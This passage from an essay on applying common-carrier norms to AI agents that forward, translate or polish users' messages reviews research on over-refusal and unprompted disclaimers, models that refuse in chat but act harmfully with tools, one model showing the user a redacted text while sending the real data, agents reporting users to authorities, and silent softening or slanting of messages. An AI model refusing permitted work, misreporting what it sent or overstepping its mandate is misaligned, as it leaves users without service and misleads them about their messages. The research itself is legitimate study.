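OpenAI also limits what a model may infer. A model should not turn a single request into a lasting preference, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the tenant once asked for a gentle letter to a friend, the model should not soften her letter to the landlord for that reason. KIberblick reports that users who ask how the model used their information should get a complete and accurate answer, which gives them some chance of discovering an unwanted addition.

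Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so teach little about difficult cases. This seems true of the pregnancy example, since hardly anyone would want an agent to announce a pregnancy in a routine email. The case would be harder if the user asked for a note to her manager requesting lighter duties until the spring. The pregnancy is the reason for the request, and her manager might refuse if the note left it out, so the agent should ask her whether to mention it.

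The angry email example also leaves out a harder case, because its main risk is that the sender will regret it. Suppose the tenant calmly wants to accuse her landlord of theft, but the agent has seen a message in which she says she found the money behind the sofa. She shows no sign of regret, and the person at risk is the landlord. An instruction to respect her final decision doesn't settle whether the agent should help her send a lie.

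### Rules, character and a draft from Microsoft

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's *Model Spec* as a set of principles and rules of action. He contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more, and he thinks the October revision may have increased this difference.

Rules let someone who wants a letter delivered know in advance what will happen to it. OpenAI defends its written rules partly for this reason, arguing that a public text lets people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. A model told only to be helpful and safe would have to decide for itself which messages to refuse. But a model with good character might handle the tenant's lie about the money better than one that looks for a matching rule and finds none.

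Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If a restriction prevented a model from sending a user's letter, the draft would favour an open refusal over evading the restriction to send it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow its *Model Spec*.

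The table applies OpenAI's October 2025 text to three of the tenant's messages. The results for the threat assume that she means it.

| What she asks the agent to do | The angry complaint | The complaint with a slur | The threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward her letter | Send it, after checking any apparent mistake | Unclear: the transformation exception does not mention forwarding and does not cover actions | Refuse |
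| Translate her letter | Translate it, insults included | Translate it, slur included | Probably refuse, because the exception does not lift the rule on illegal behaviour |
| Polish her letter | Polish it as she asks | Correct the grammar, but add no new slur | Refuse to improve it |
| Compose a letter from her instruction | Write it, and be rude if she explicitly asks for that | Decline to include the slur, say so, and offer a letter without it | Refuse |

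## How often do models refuse or add warnings to content they are asked to pass on?

OpenAI's transformation exception lets its models translate violent or hateful text that a user already has. Researchers have tested what models do with such text in practice mostly by asking them to translate or summarise it. They have often used models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. They have paid much less attention to agents that send messages.

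### Criminal cases at a Swiss court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court works in several languages, and its staff use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and short summaries. In criminal cases, the models sometimes refuse or add warnings. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues used TF-RefusalBench, a test they built from the court's public rulings, to measure how often this happens (*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, 2026).

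Earlier tests counted refusals of harmless questions. XSTest, from 2024, contains 250 questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench, from the same year, has more than 80,000 seemingly harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Newer models refuse few of the XSTest questions. But a criminal ruling can contain material that is actually disturbing, and a faithful translation has to keep it.

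The researchers used a list of obscene and violent words to narrow more than 15,000 documents down to 648 passages. Three AI models ranked these by severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 were in a category for sexual content and minors, and 11 described physical violence. The originals were in German or French. The researchers used another model, Grok 4.3, to translate them into the other languages, including English, because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages.

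Combining the 100 passages with four languages and various instructions to translate or summarise produced 5,200 prompts. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, each received every prompt three times. Three other AI models then voted on whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer.

| Model | Refused to translate | Refused to summarise | Disclaimer on translation | Disclaimer on summary |
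|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 7.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 6.4% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3 never refused or commented, so refusals are not inevitable even with material this severe. Gemma almost never refused, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. One response called the act in the passage horrific and noted how disturbing the subject was. The researchers point out that court staff could take such comments as an attempt to influence their view of a case.

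OpenAI, which made GPT-OSS, excludes sexual content involving minors from its transformation exception. Some of GPT-OSS's refusals may therefore follow company policy, if a court's account of a crime counts as such content.

In summaries of all 648 passages, refusals and disclaimers were rare outside the worst 100, so these figures are not failure rates for the court's ordinary work, let alone for letters to landlords. The tenant's angry complaint is far milder than any of those 100 passages, and most models would probably translate it without refusing or adding a warning. The results are less informative about her slur, because none of the final 100 passages was in the discrimination and hate category.

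### Language, chance and a sentence of context

Refusals and disclaimers varied widely with the target language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English and to about half that share in each of the other languages. A message's chances of getting through can therefore depend on which language the recipient reads. The researchers suspect that safety training is uneven across languages.

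The odds of a refusal were also about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS when the instruction was in the language of the original passage instead of the language of the translation. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because only the instruction changed. The difference puts people who depend on translation at a disadvantage. A Swiss clerk who knows both languages can write the instruction in either, but the tenant can't write to her agent in Portuguese.

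Whether a model refused or added a disclaimer depended partly on chance. About 27% of the variation came from differences between runs of an identical prompt. Across the five models, 19% of prompts led to a refusal or disclaimer at least once in three attempts, but only 6% did so all three times.

This inconsistency makes many refusals easy to get around, since the tenant can just ask again. It also makes them hard to justify. A telegraph office that accepted a message from one customer and rejected the same words from the next would not have been impartial, and refusing at random does not protect recipients very well either.

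Telling Llama in one sentence that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court cut its refusals by about half. A much longer instruction explained the court's work, gave Llama permission to reproduce violent material and told it not to refuse or add warnings. Surprisingly, this mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. The experiment covered one model and 500 prompts, half of them chosen because Llama had refused or added a disclaimer before, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

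Removing refusals from the model itself was more effective, but it also weakened Llama's resistance to harmful requests.

### Swearing and abusive posts

Ordinary online writing resembles the tenant's letters more than a criminal ruling does. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) tested translation on four collections of tweets and forum posts full of slang, spelling mistakes and swearing. One of the models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused at most 3% of the texts in any collection when the prompt simply asked for a translation.

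The researchers then added the guidelines that human translators had followed for these texts, and refusals rose to as much as 8%. They think this was probably because every set of guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity. But each set contained 12 instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that one. Llama also failed to translate some texts that were very short or looked incomplete, such as a lone hashtag, so not every failure was an objection to the content.

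If the researchers' explanation is right, asking for a faithful translation can make a refusal more likely. The Swiss results fit this, since naming the court reduced refusals more than giving explicit permission did. Perhaps any mention of offensive material in the instructions makes a model more likely to treat the whole request as harmful. If so, the tenant might do better to explain that she is writing to her landlord about a leak than to insist that her agent keep every insult.

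Refusals to translate have been a known problem since at least 2024, when Qian and colleagues described them. They particularly hinder content moderators, who need to know what an abusive post says before deciding whether to remove it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, used Llama 3.1 8B to translate posts from 17 languages into English so that software could detect abuse. Extra training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language. People checked a sample of posts that the original model had refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

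Nishimwe and colleagues likewise saw no such refusals from Tower, a model built for translation. A dedicated translation tool can therefore come close to the carrier norm, at least on refusals. This is harder for a general agent, which also writes its own messages and must be able to decline some of them.

Editing can trigger refusals too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to improve social media posts on contested topics, and some models refused to edit posts that contained hate speech or other offensive language. The study excluded those cases to avoid biasing its results. That was reasonable for its purposes, but its main findings therefore cover only the posts that models agreed to edit.

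### Repeating a text word for word

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether agents forward a lawful message unchanged when told to. In the closest study, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) told models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages.

When asked to repeat pages of text, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. Around 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although it repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had refused for its length. Without those refusals, its rate would have been close to GPT-5's. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of pages on topics heavily censored in China.

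The tenant's letter is much shorter than most of these pages, so length should rarely be a problem. But it is also much ruder than Wikipedia, which could raise the refusal rate. An agent with a forwarding tool may not need to reproduce the text, since it can tell the email program which message to send. Because some of these differences could lower the rate and others could raise it, 1.2% is not a reliable estimate for forwarding.

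GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed the Harvey Weinstein case, on the grounds that the allegations "could be defamatory". It declined another page on the grounds that it could not verify recent claims about real people. In *O'Brien*, Judge Magruder wanted to spare telegraph clerks from having to make this kind of judgment. A model that applied the same caution to the tenant's letters might refuse to pass on a true accusation of theft. But GPT-5 repeated many other pages about public figures, so a user could not easily have predicted which ones it would refuse.

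Refusals also changed over time without announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, citing medical details. These are small groups of pages, and Dai and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had changed a policy. GPT-4.1 also became stricter about abortion that month. They ruled out a chance result from a single run by giving it the main abortion page another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and failed to repeat the text the other 12 times.

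Verizon customers could read in a newspaper that the company had refused texts from an abortion rights group, but a person whose agent suddenly becomes stricter may have no way of knowing that it has changed or that other users have the same problem.

### Do newer models still refuse harmless requests?

The most capable models now refuse very few harmless requests in their makers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives results for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when it ran without a system prompt (the instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything), and 0.34% on Anthropic's website, where it has one.

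The instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from about 94.7% to 99.5%. Wrongful refusals rose slightly, but harmful answers fell by much more, which looks like a good trade for a general chatbot. The sentence about the Swiss court reduced refusals, so the same model can be more or less willing to help depending on who deploys it.

But these tests cover general requests, and Anthropic does not report a separate rate for translating or forwarding a user's text. It also ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic cybersecurity filters still block some harmless requests, so a user can get a refusal even when the model itself would not have refused.

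Another weakness of sentences that give context is that anyone can write them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, somewhat more readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, did. This helps someone pretending to be a court clerk as much as it helps an honest clerk whose employer has not set up the model properly.

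In one of Anthropic's tests about influence campaigns, the model helped write legitimate messages for social media. It declined to help distribute them deceptively, with a coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. The tenant's plan to send 500 letters involves no disguise, so this example doesn't show whether the model would send them.

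### When the model can act

OpenAI's rules are stricter about sending a text than about translating it, but in several experiments, models were less careful when they could act than when they could not.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools that could carry them out. All eight refused less often when they had the tools and an instruction to use them. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell the most, from 94.1% to 9.6%. Telling a model it was an agent made little difference by itself. Refusals fell once the tools were available, even with an instruction to answer in conversation, and usually fell further with an instruction to act.

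Three of these models also took the Swiss court test:

| Model | Refused to translate court passages | Refused harmful requests in conversation | Refused harmful requests with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 96.8% | 29.5% |

Gemma refused 67.3% of the harmful tasks with tools and almost none of the translations, so a model can refuse many harmful actions without refusing legitimate translations. Three models are too few to show whether models that refuse more harmful actions usually refuse more translations too. The harmful tasks also covered much more than messages, so Gemma may refuse to send threats at a different rate.

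*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap with 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, a model took the unsafe action for 66% of the requests it had refused in conversation. It concluded that a model's refusal rate in conversation was a poor guide to its safety with tools. If the tenant's agent told her in a chat that it would never help threaten her landlord, this would be weak evidence that it would not send the threat.

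Larger models have this problem too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six of the most capable models at the time and found that refusals in text did not reliably carry over to actions. GPT-5.2 sometimes showed the user a text with personal information blacked out while sending the real information through a tool. This is almost the reverse of silent alteration, because only the user's copy was altered. A user who wants to know what her agent sent should therefore check the sent message rather than the agent's account of it.

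*MLA-Trust* (2025) is an older test that came closer to actual posting. Researchers told agents that could operate apps and websites to publish offensive posts on social platforms. Two open models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and DeepSeek-VL2, refused only 20% and 23% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest refusal rate for writing harmful tweets, at 47%. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

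These experiments measured how often agents carry out harmful tasks, but none reports how often agents wrongly refuse to send something harmless, which is the figure most relevant to a carrier norm. A useful test would give an agent a mailbox and a set of lawful but unpleasant letters, ask it to send them, and compare what arrived with what the user wrote. The test would also need some real threats, because an agent that sent everything would get a perfect score on the lawful letters.

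An agent that can send email can also write to people its user never mentioned. In SnitchBench and similar tests, agents have contacted the authorities or the media about evidence of serious wrongdoing, according to *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026). OpenAI's rule against models acting as enforcers is meant to prevent this. But these tests use evidence of great harm, so they don't show how likely the tenant's agent is to report an angry letter, or even a threat to break someone's legs.

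## Do models change the meaning of what they pass on?

A model can change the meaning of a message even when it doesn't refuse or add a warning. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs or swear words, three times each. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Ten language experts then rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Only 15.6% of the sentences they rated taboo were still taboo after paraphrasing, and about 59% of those they rated derogatory had become informal or polite. In one example, the model replaced an anti-gay slur with "individual".

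Any paraphrase needs new words, but most of the model's changes cleaned up the language, which nobody had asked it to do.

### What polishing removes

A tenant who asks her agent to polish a letter presumably wants some changes, but those changes may leave the landlord unable to tell how angry she is. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave four open-weight models thousands of messages with the prompt "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." They trained software to estimate how hostile or rude a message was, and checked how closely its estimates matched people's ratings of the originals. The table shows how much of that match remained after polishing and, for comparison, after translation software put messages into German and back.

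| Treatment | Words changed | Hostility | Politeness | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing by Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 98% |
| Polishing by Qwen3 14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 98% |

When polishing messages, Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The polished messages stayed on topic, but openly hostile ones ended up much like mildly dismissive ones. Chen and Chen retrained their software on polished messages to test whether familiarity with them would help, but it recovered only 39% of the information it had lost about hostility. Readers can't tell two messages apart if polishing makes them nearly identical. However, these readers were software, and a person who knows the sender may have other clues.

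Qwen's results show that polishing doesn't have to cause this damage, and translation caused far less of it than Llama's polishing. Asking a model to keep the writer's exact tone didn't reliably help. One model ignored the request, and where the request worked, it was because the model changed almost nothing.

Softening can also harm the recipient. Suppose the tenant drafts a letter threatening to break the landlord's legs and asks her agent to polish it, and the agent turns it into a firm request for repairs. The landlord then gets no warning that he may need to protect himself.

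*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that even a request to correct only the grammar can change the meaning. Three commercial models edited student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student thought America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to change more than the grammar.

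### Changing a writer's opinion

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, looked for this kind of change on a larger scale. The researchers gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and atheism. They asked the models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts, and told them to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

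The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five programs each converted the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compared that list with the averages for texts that people had labelled as for or against, and estimated how likely the text was to be in favour. The final score averaged these estimates, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. On texts with known labels, the score fell on the correct side about 87% of the time for posts and 90% for arguments.

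On most topics, a model's edits shifted opinions in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Some edits reversed the writer's position. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" as one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis because a user would probably notice them, but counted them separately. The table gives the figures for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model from OpenAI.

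| Topic | Gemma: opponents' texts reversed | Gemma: supporters' texts reversed | Luna: opponents' texts reversed | Luna: supporters' texts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

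Luna reversed fewer texts than Gemma on most of these topics, but it still reversed far more on one side than on the other. The exact rates are uncertain because no human readers checked the scores. If one side of a debate tends to write more crudely, the programs could score a politer tone as a change of opinion. The scores also measure confidence, so a clearer statement of the same view can look like a stronger view.

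Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write a statement of its own belief on every topic. The models' edits tended to shift users' posts towards the models' own stated opinions, but the correlation was only 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, the models wrote favourably about atheism but tended to edit users' posts against it. An agent's stated opinions are therefore a poor guide to how it will change the opinions in a user's posts.

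### From one edit to a whole network

Most of these shifts are too small for anyone to notice in a single post. Tsirtsis and colleagues extended Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 mathematical model of social influence to work out what happens when the same AI edits everybody's posts.

In the simplest version, the AI turns a writer's opinion x into mx + (1 − m)v, where v is the opinion the AI treats as neutral and m is the weight it leaves on x. Each reader then forms a new opinion, which is a weighted average of the reader's fixed starting opinion, with weight s (for stubbornness), and the average of the edited opinions the reader sees, with weight 1 − s. Everyone then posts again, and the process repeats.

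Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with v = 0.8, m = 0.9 and s = 0.2.

1. The AI's first edit moves each post to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.
2. People read these posts and move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524.
3. They write new posts at 0.524, which the AI edits to about 0.552, and readers move to about 0.541.
4. Opinions keep rising in smaller and smaller steps until another round changes nothing. At that point x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8).

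Solving for x gives (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.586. Without the AI, everyone would have stayed at 0.5. The shift of 0.086 is nearly three times the 0.03 of a single edit, because each round of editing starts from opinions that earlier rounds have already shifted. If people are more stubborn, with s at 0.5 instead of 0.2, opinion settles at about 0.527, a shift slightly smaller than that of one edit.

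This calculation assumes that the AI edits every post by the same formula, that readers take an edited post for the writer's real opinion, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that nothing outside the network changes anyone's mind. Readers who knew about the editing might discount what they read.

The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. Only some users adopted the AI, users varied in stubbornness, and the shifts came from Gemma's actual edits. Average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. On abortion, with 60% of users adopting the AI, it moved by up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single round of editing, which could still be a small change if the single-round shift was tiny. The connections between users were real, but the researchers invented the users' starting opinions and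 stubbornness, so the simulations show only what could happen on a platform.

These changes matter little in a letter to a landlord, but they matter more for the carrier's duty of impartiality. A company whose model edits millions of posts could tilt a public debate without refusing anyone service, whereas a telegraph clerk who toned down a telegram affected only one conversation.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

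X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the AI model Grok to give readers context on posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it using X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Another AI model classified the 1,170 claims that Grok produced. On pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, most supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it.

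X's instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers left out each one in turn. The third asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional.) Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016 or earlier. But it compared Grok's answers with and without the guideline, which is much better evidence that the guideline caused the bias than a count of biased answers would be. The guideline does not mention abortion, and X may not have intended its effect. A company that wants an impartial agent therefore has to test what its instructions do as well as read them.

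Grok left the posts unchanged, so its explanations are closer to disclaimers than to silent alterations. But the person who wrote a post may never see what Grok told readers about it. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would prevent this. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act require some companies to address systemic risks, but a slight bias in edited or explained posts probably would not count as one.

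### Translations and summaries

Models can translate some senders better than others without being told to. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, used several open-weight models to translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. The models translated speeches from the main parties of the left and right better than those from outsider parties. The follow-up study *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) traced this gap to the models' initial training on large amounts of text. Models did worse on speeches from parties whose language they assigned a lower probability, and later training hardly helped. Both studies scored translations largely by their similarity to existing ones, so a lower score does not always mean the message changed.

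A single word in the request can also affect a translation. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes, using a term such as "enemy" or "neighbour" in the request without naming the target language. The models chose a language instead of asking which one the user wanted, and their behaviour varied with the term.

Summaries raise a different problem, because the software that writes them often belongs to the recipient. Apple Intelligence automatically summarises texts, emails and notifications on hundreds of millions of devices, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) found that Apple's model mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of its news story summaries when the character was White, but in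 over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. In 900 deliberately ambiguous situations, it invented a connection 15% of the time, usually one that matched a stereotype. As AppleInsider points out, AI Forensics acknowledged that it had designed these messages to expose bias and that real ones may differ.

heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that Apple switched off its summaries of news notifications after media criticism and later brought them back in a test version of its software. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes the warning added on their return, that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". Such a warning helps a recipient, who can open the original, but it would not help the tenant, who cannot know that her landlord's phone has turned her letter into "Question about ceiling".

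If both sides use agents, a message may go through several such changes. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed a short news article through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. On average, about 9 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted better than figures, quotations and expressions of doubt. The instruction invited some cutting, and few real messages will pass through 100 agents. Worryingly, people rated the texts that had been through these chains as more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer of the facts.

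### Is a silent change worse than a refusal?

Refusing to pass on a message is usually better than changing its meaning, because a tenant whose agent refuses to send her letter can try again, rewrite it or send it herself. If the agent instead makes her warning that she will stop paying rent vague, she and the landlord may not discover the misunderstanding until the rent doesn't arrive.

Other people are also less likely to notice a silent change than a refusal. NARAL could take Verizon's refusal to a newspaper, but the people who wrote the posts in the Tsirtsis study could not have discovered a consistent bias from their own posts, because it only became visible across hundreds of posts.

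Some responses fall between the two. When Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat web pages, some agreed to give the full text but stopped partway through, which the researchers called "deceptive engagement". Others offered to repeat the page without the graphic parts. The offer is much better, even if the user gets less of the text, because she can decide whether a shortened version is useful.

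Still, a refusal can do more harm than a small change. If the tenant is on a plane when her agent refuses to send the letter, the landlord hears nothing before her Friday deadline. If she has no other way to write to him in Portuguese, she may be unable to get her message to him at all. If the letter calls him "unfair" instead of "a greedy liar", he at least learns about the leak and the deadline. The polishing results suggest this case is realistic, since the topic survived far better than the hostility did. So a silent change of tone can be the lesser harm when the sender has no other way to get her message through. Even then, she gains nothing from not being told, since the agent could tell her about the change in one sentence and give her a chance to correct it.

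### Can users catch the changes themselves?

A defender of AI editing could reply that users ask for polish and can read the result before they send it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote short political opinions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their views.

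The writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. This supports the reply, because it is hard to call a text unfaithful if its author has read it and thinks it says what she meant.

However, the writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and they missed or accepted changes that other people could see. Readers who did not know about the AI rated the writers' views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and found the writers more confident and slightly less angry. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the AI had a full paragraph to work from instead of a few notes. Most writers had said that they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, but they were answering a general question, not looking at their own paragraphs. A tenant with her home at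 stake might also read more carefully than a survey participant.

Röttger and colleagues tried several remedies. Warning writers about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions and using software to pick the one closest to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that competes for users therefore has little reason to adopt the one remedy that worked.

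The reply also applies only to text that the user reads and understands. It does not cover a letter that an agent sends while the tenant is asleep, a summary on the landlord's phone, or a translation into a language the tenant can't read. The landlord may be no better able to catch a mistake in the translation. *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (2026) found that people who saw only the AI's version of a relative's message could not tell whether an awkward phrase was a translation error or what the relative had meant. Showing them the original alongside it let them check. If the tenant's agent attached her English letter to the Portuguese one, the landlord could at least ask someone who reads English to compare them.

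## Does the carrier comparison hold for AI agents?

Agents soften messages, slant them and sometimes refuse to pass them on, so users could benefit from a rule that limits this. Telegraph and telephone law is a good source for such a rule only if AI companies resemble carriers in the ways that justified the carriers' duties.

### The case for carriage

In July 2026, Vryonis, who blogs as vrypan, argued that language models are becoming infrastructure because people increasingly learn, work and communicate through them, and that the closest precedent is the telephone network. Society let telephone companies recover their enormous investments by charging for access, but did not let them decide who could make lawful calls or what services others could build on the network. In his view, AI companies should likewise charge as much as customers will pay and let them use the results for any lawful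 purpose.

Vryonis's main example is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. He compares a provider that blocks distillation to a telephone company that keeps competing services off its lines. He accepts that a right to distil would probably raise prices, since a provider that sold access below cost would be subsidising its future competitors.

This argument concerns what customers do with a model's output. It doesn't settle whether the model may refuse to produce the output, as when the tenant's agent won't translate her letter. But it extends to her case fairly easily, because a telephone company that could not choose among lawful calls could not control their content either.

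The small number of AI companies is another reason for carrier norms, since a policy they all shared could shut a view out almost everywhere. Suppose three providers each refuse 2% of lawful letters. All three would refuse the same letter only about 8 times in a million if their refusals were unrelated, but 20,000 times in a million if they followed the same policy. Volokh points out that even slight interference with a group's ability to persuade people can change the result of a close election.

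Models now differ widely in what they refuse, as the Swiss court test showed. But politicians can also pressure a few companies more easily than many. In March 2025, Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treats the subpoenas as political pressure too, this time from Republicans.

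Supporters of carriage can also argue that the user is the speaker, and a recent case gives them some support. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the federal hacking law. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the user was the one accessing Amazon's site and the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by the technology blog Techdirt. Supporters could likewise say that the tenant is speaking to her landlord and the agent is her tool.

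The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on the software's design, in which the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. An agent that sends email from its provider's servers works differently. The judges also said that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). They left open tort claims, which include defamation, so the ruling doesn't decide who is legally responsible for a libel in the tenant's letter. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported.

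### Neutrality for businesses

Several recent proposals for "AI neutrality" also borrow from carrier law, but they protect the businesses that buy access to models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, starts with a dispute over Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Anthropic's Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic co-founder explained that selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd". In 1901, South Carolina's supreme court had rejected a similar reason from a telephone company.

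Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality. Their sample bill copies much of its language from section 202 of the Communications Act. The bill would also make providers publish their policies on denying service.

Suppose a startup has built the tenant's agent on Claude. Under this bill, Anthropic could not cut the startup off for competing with an Anthropic product. But it would probably be legal for Claude to refuse to translate rude letters if it refused all customers alike, so the tenant would gain only the right to read the policy.

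In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) cite the duties of railroads, telegraphs and telephones, but ask only that model providers treat companies that build on their models fairly. They note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans similar discrimination by large platforms, though the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

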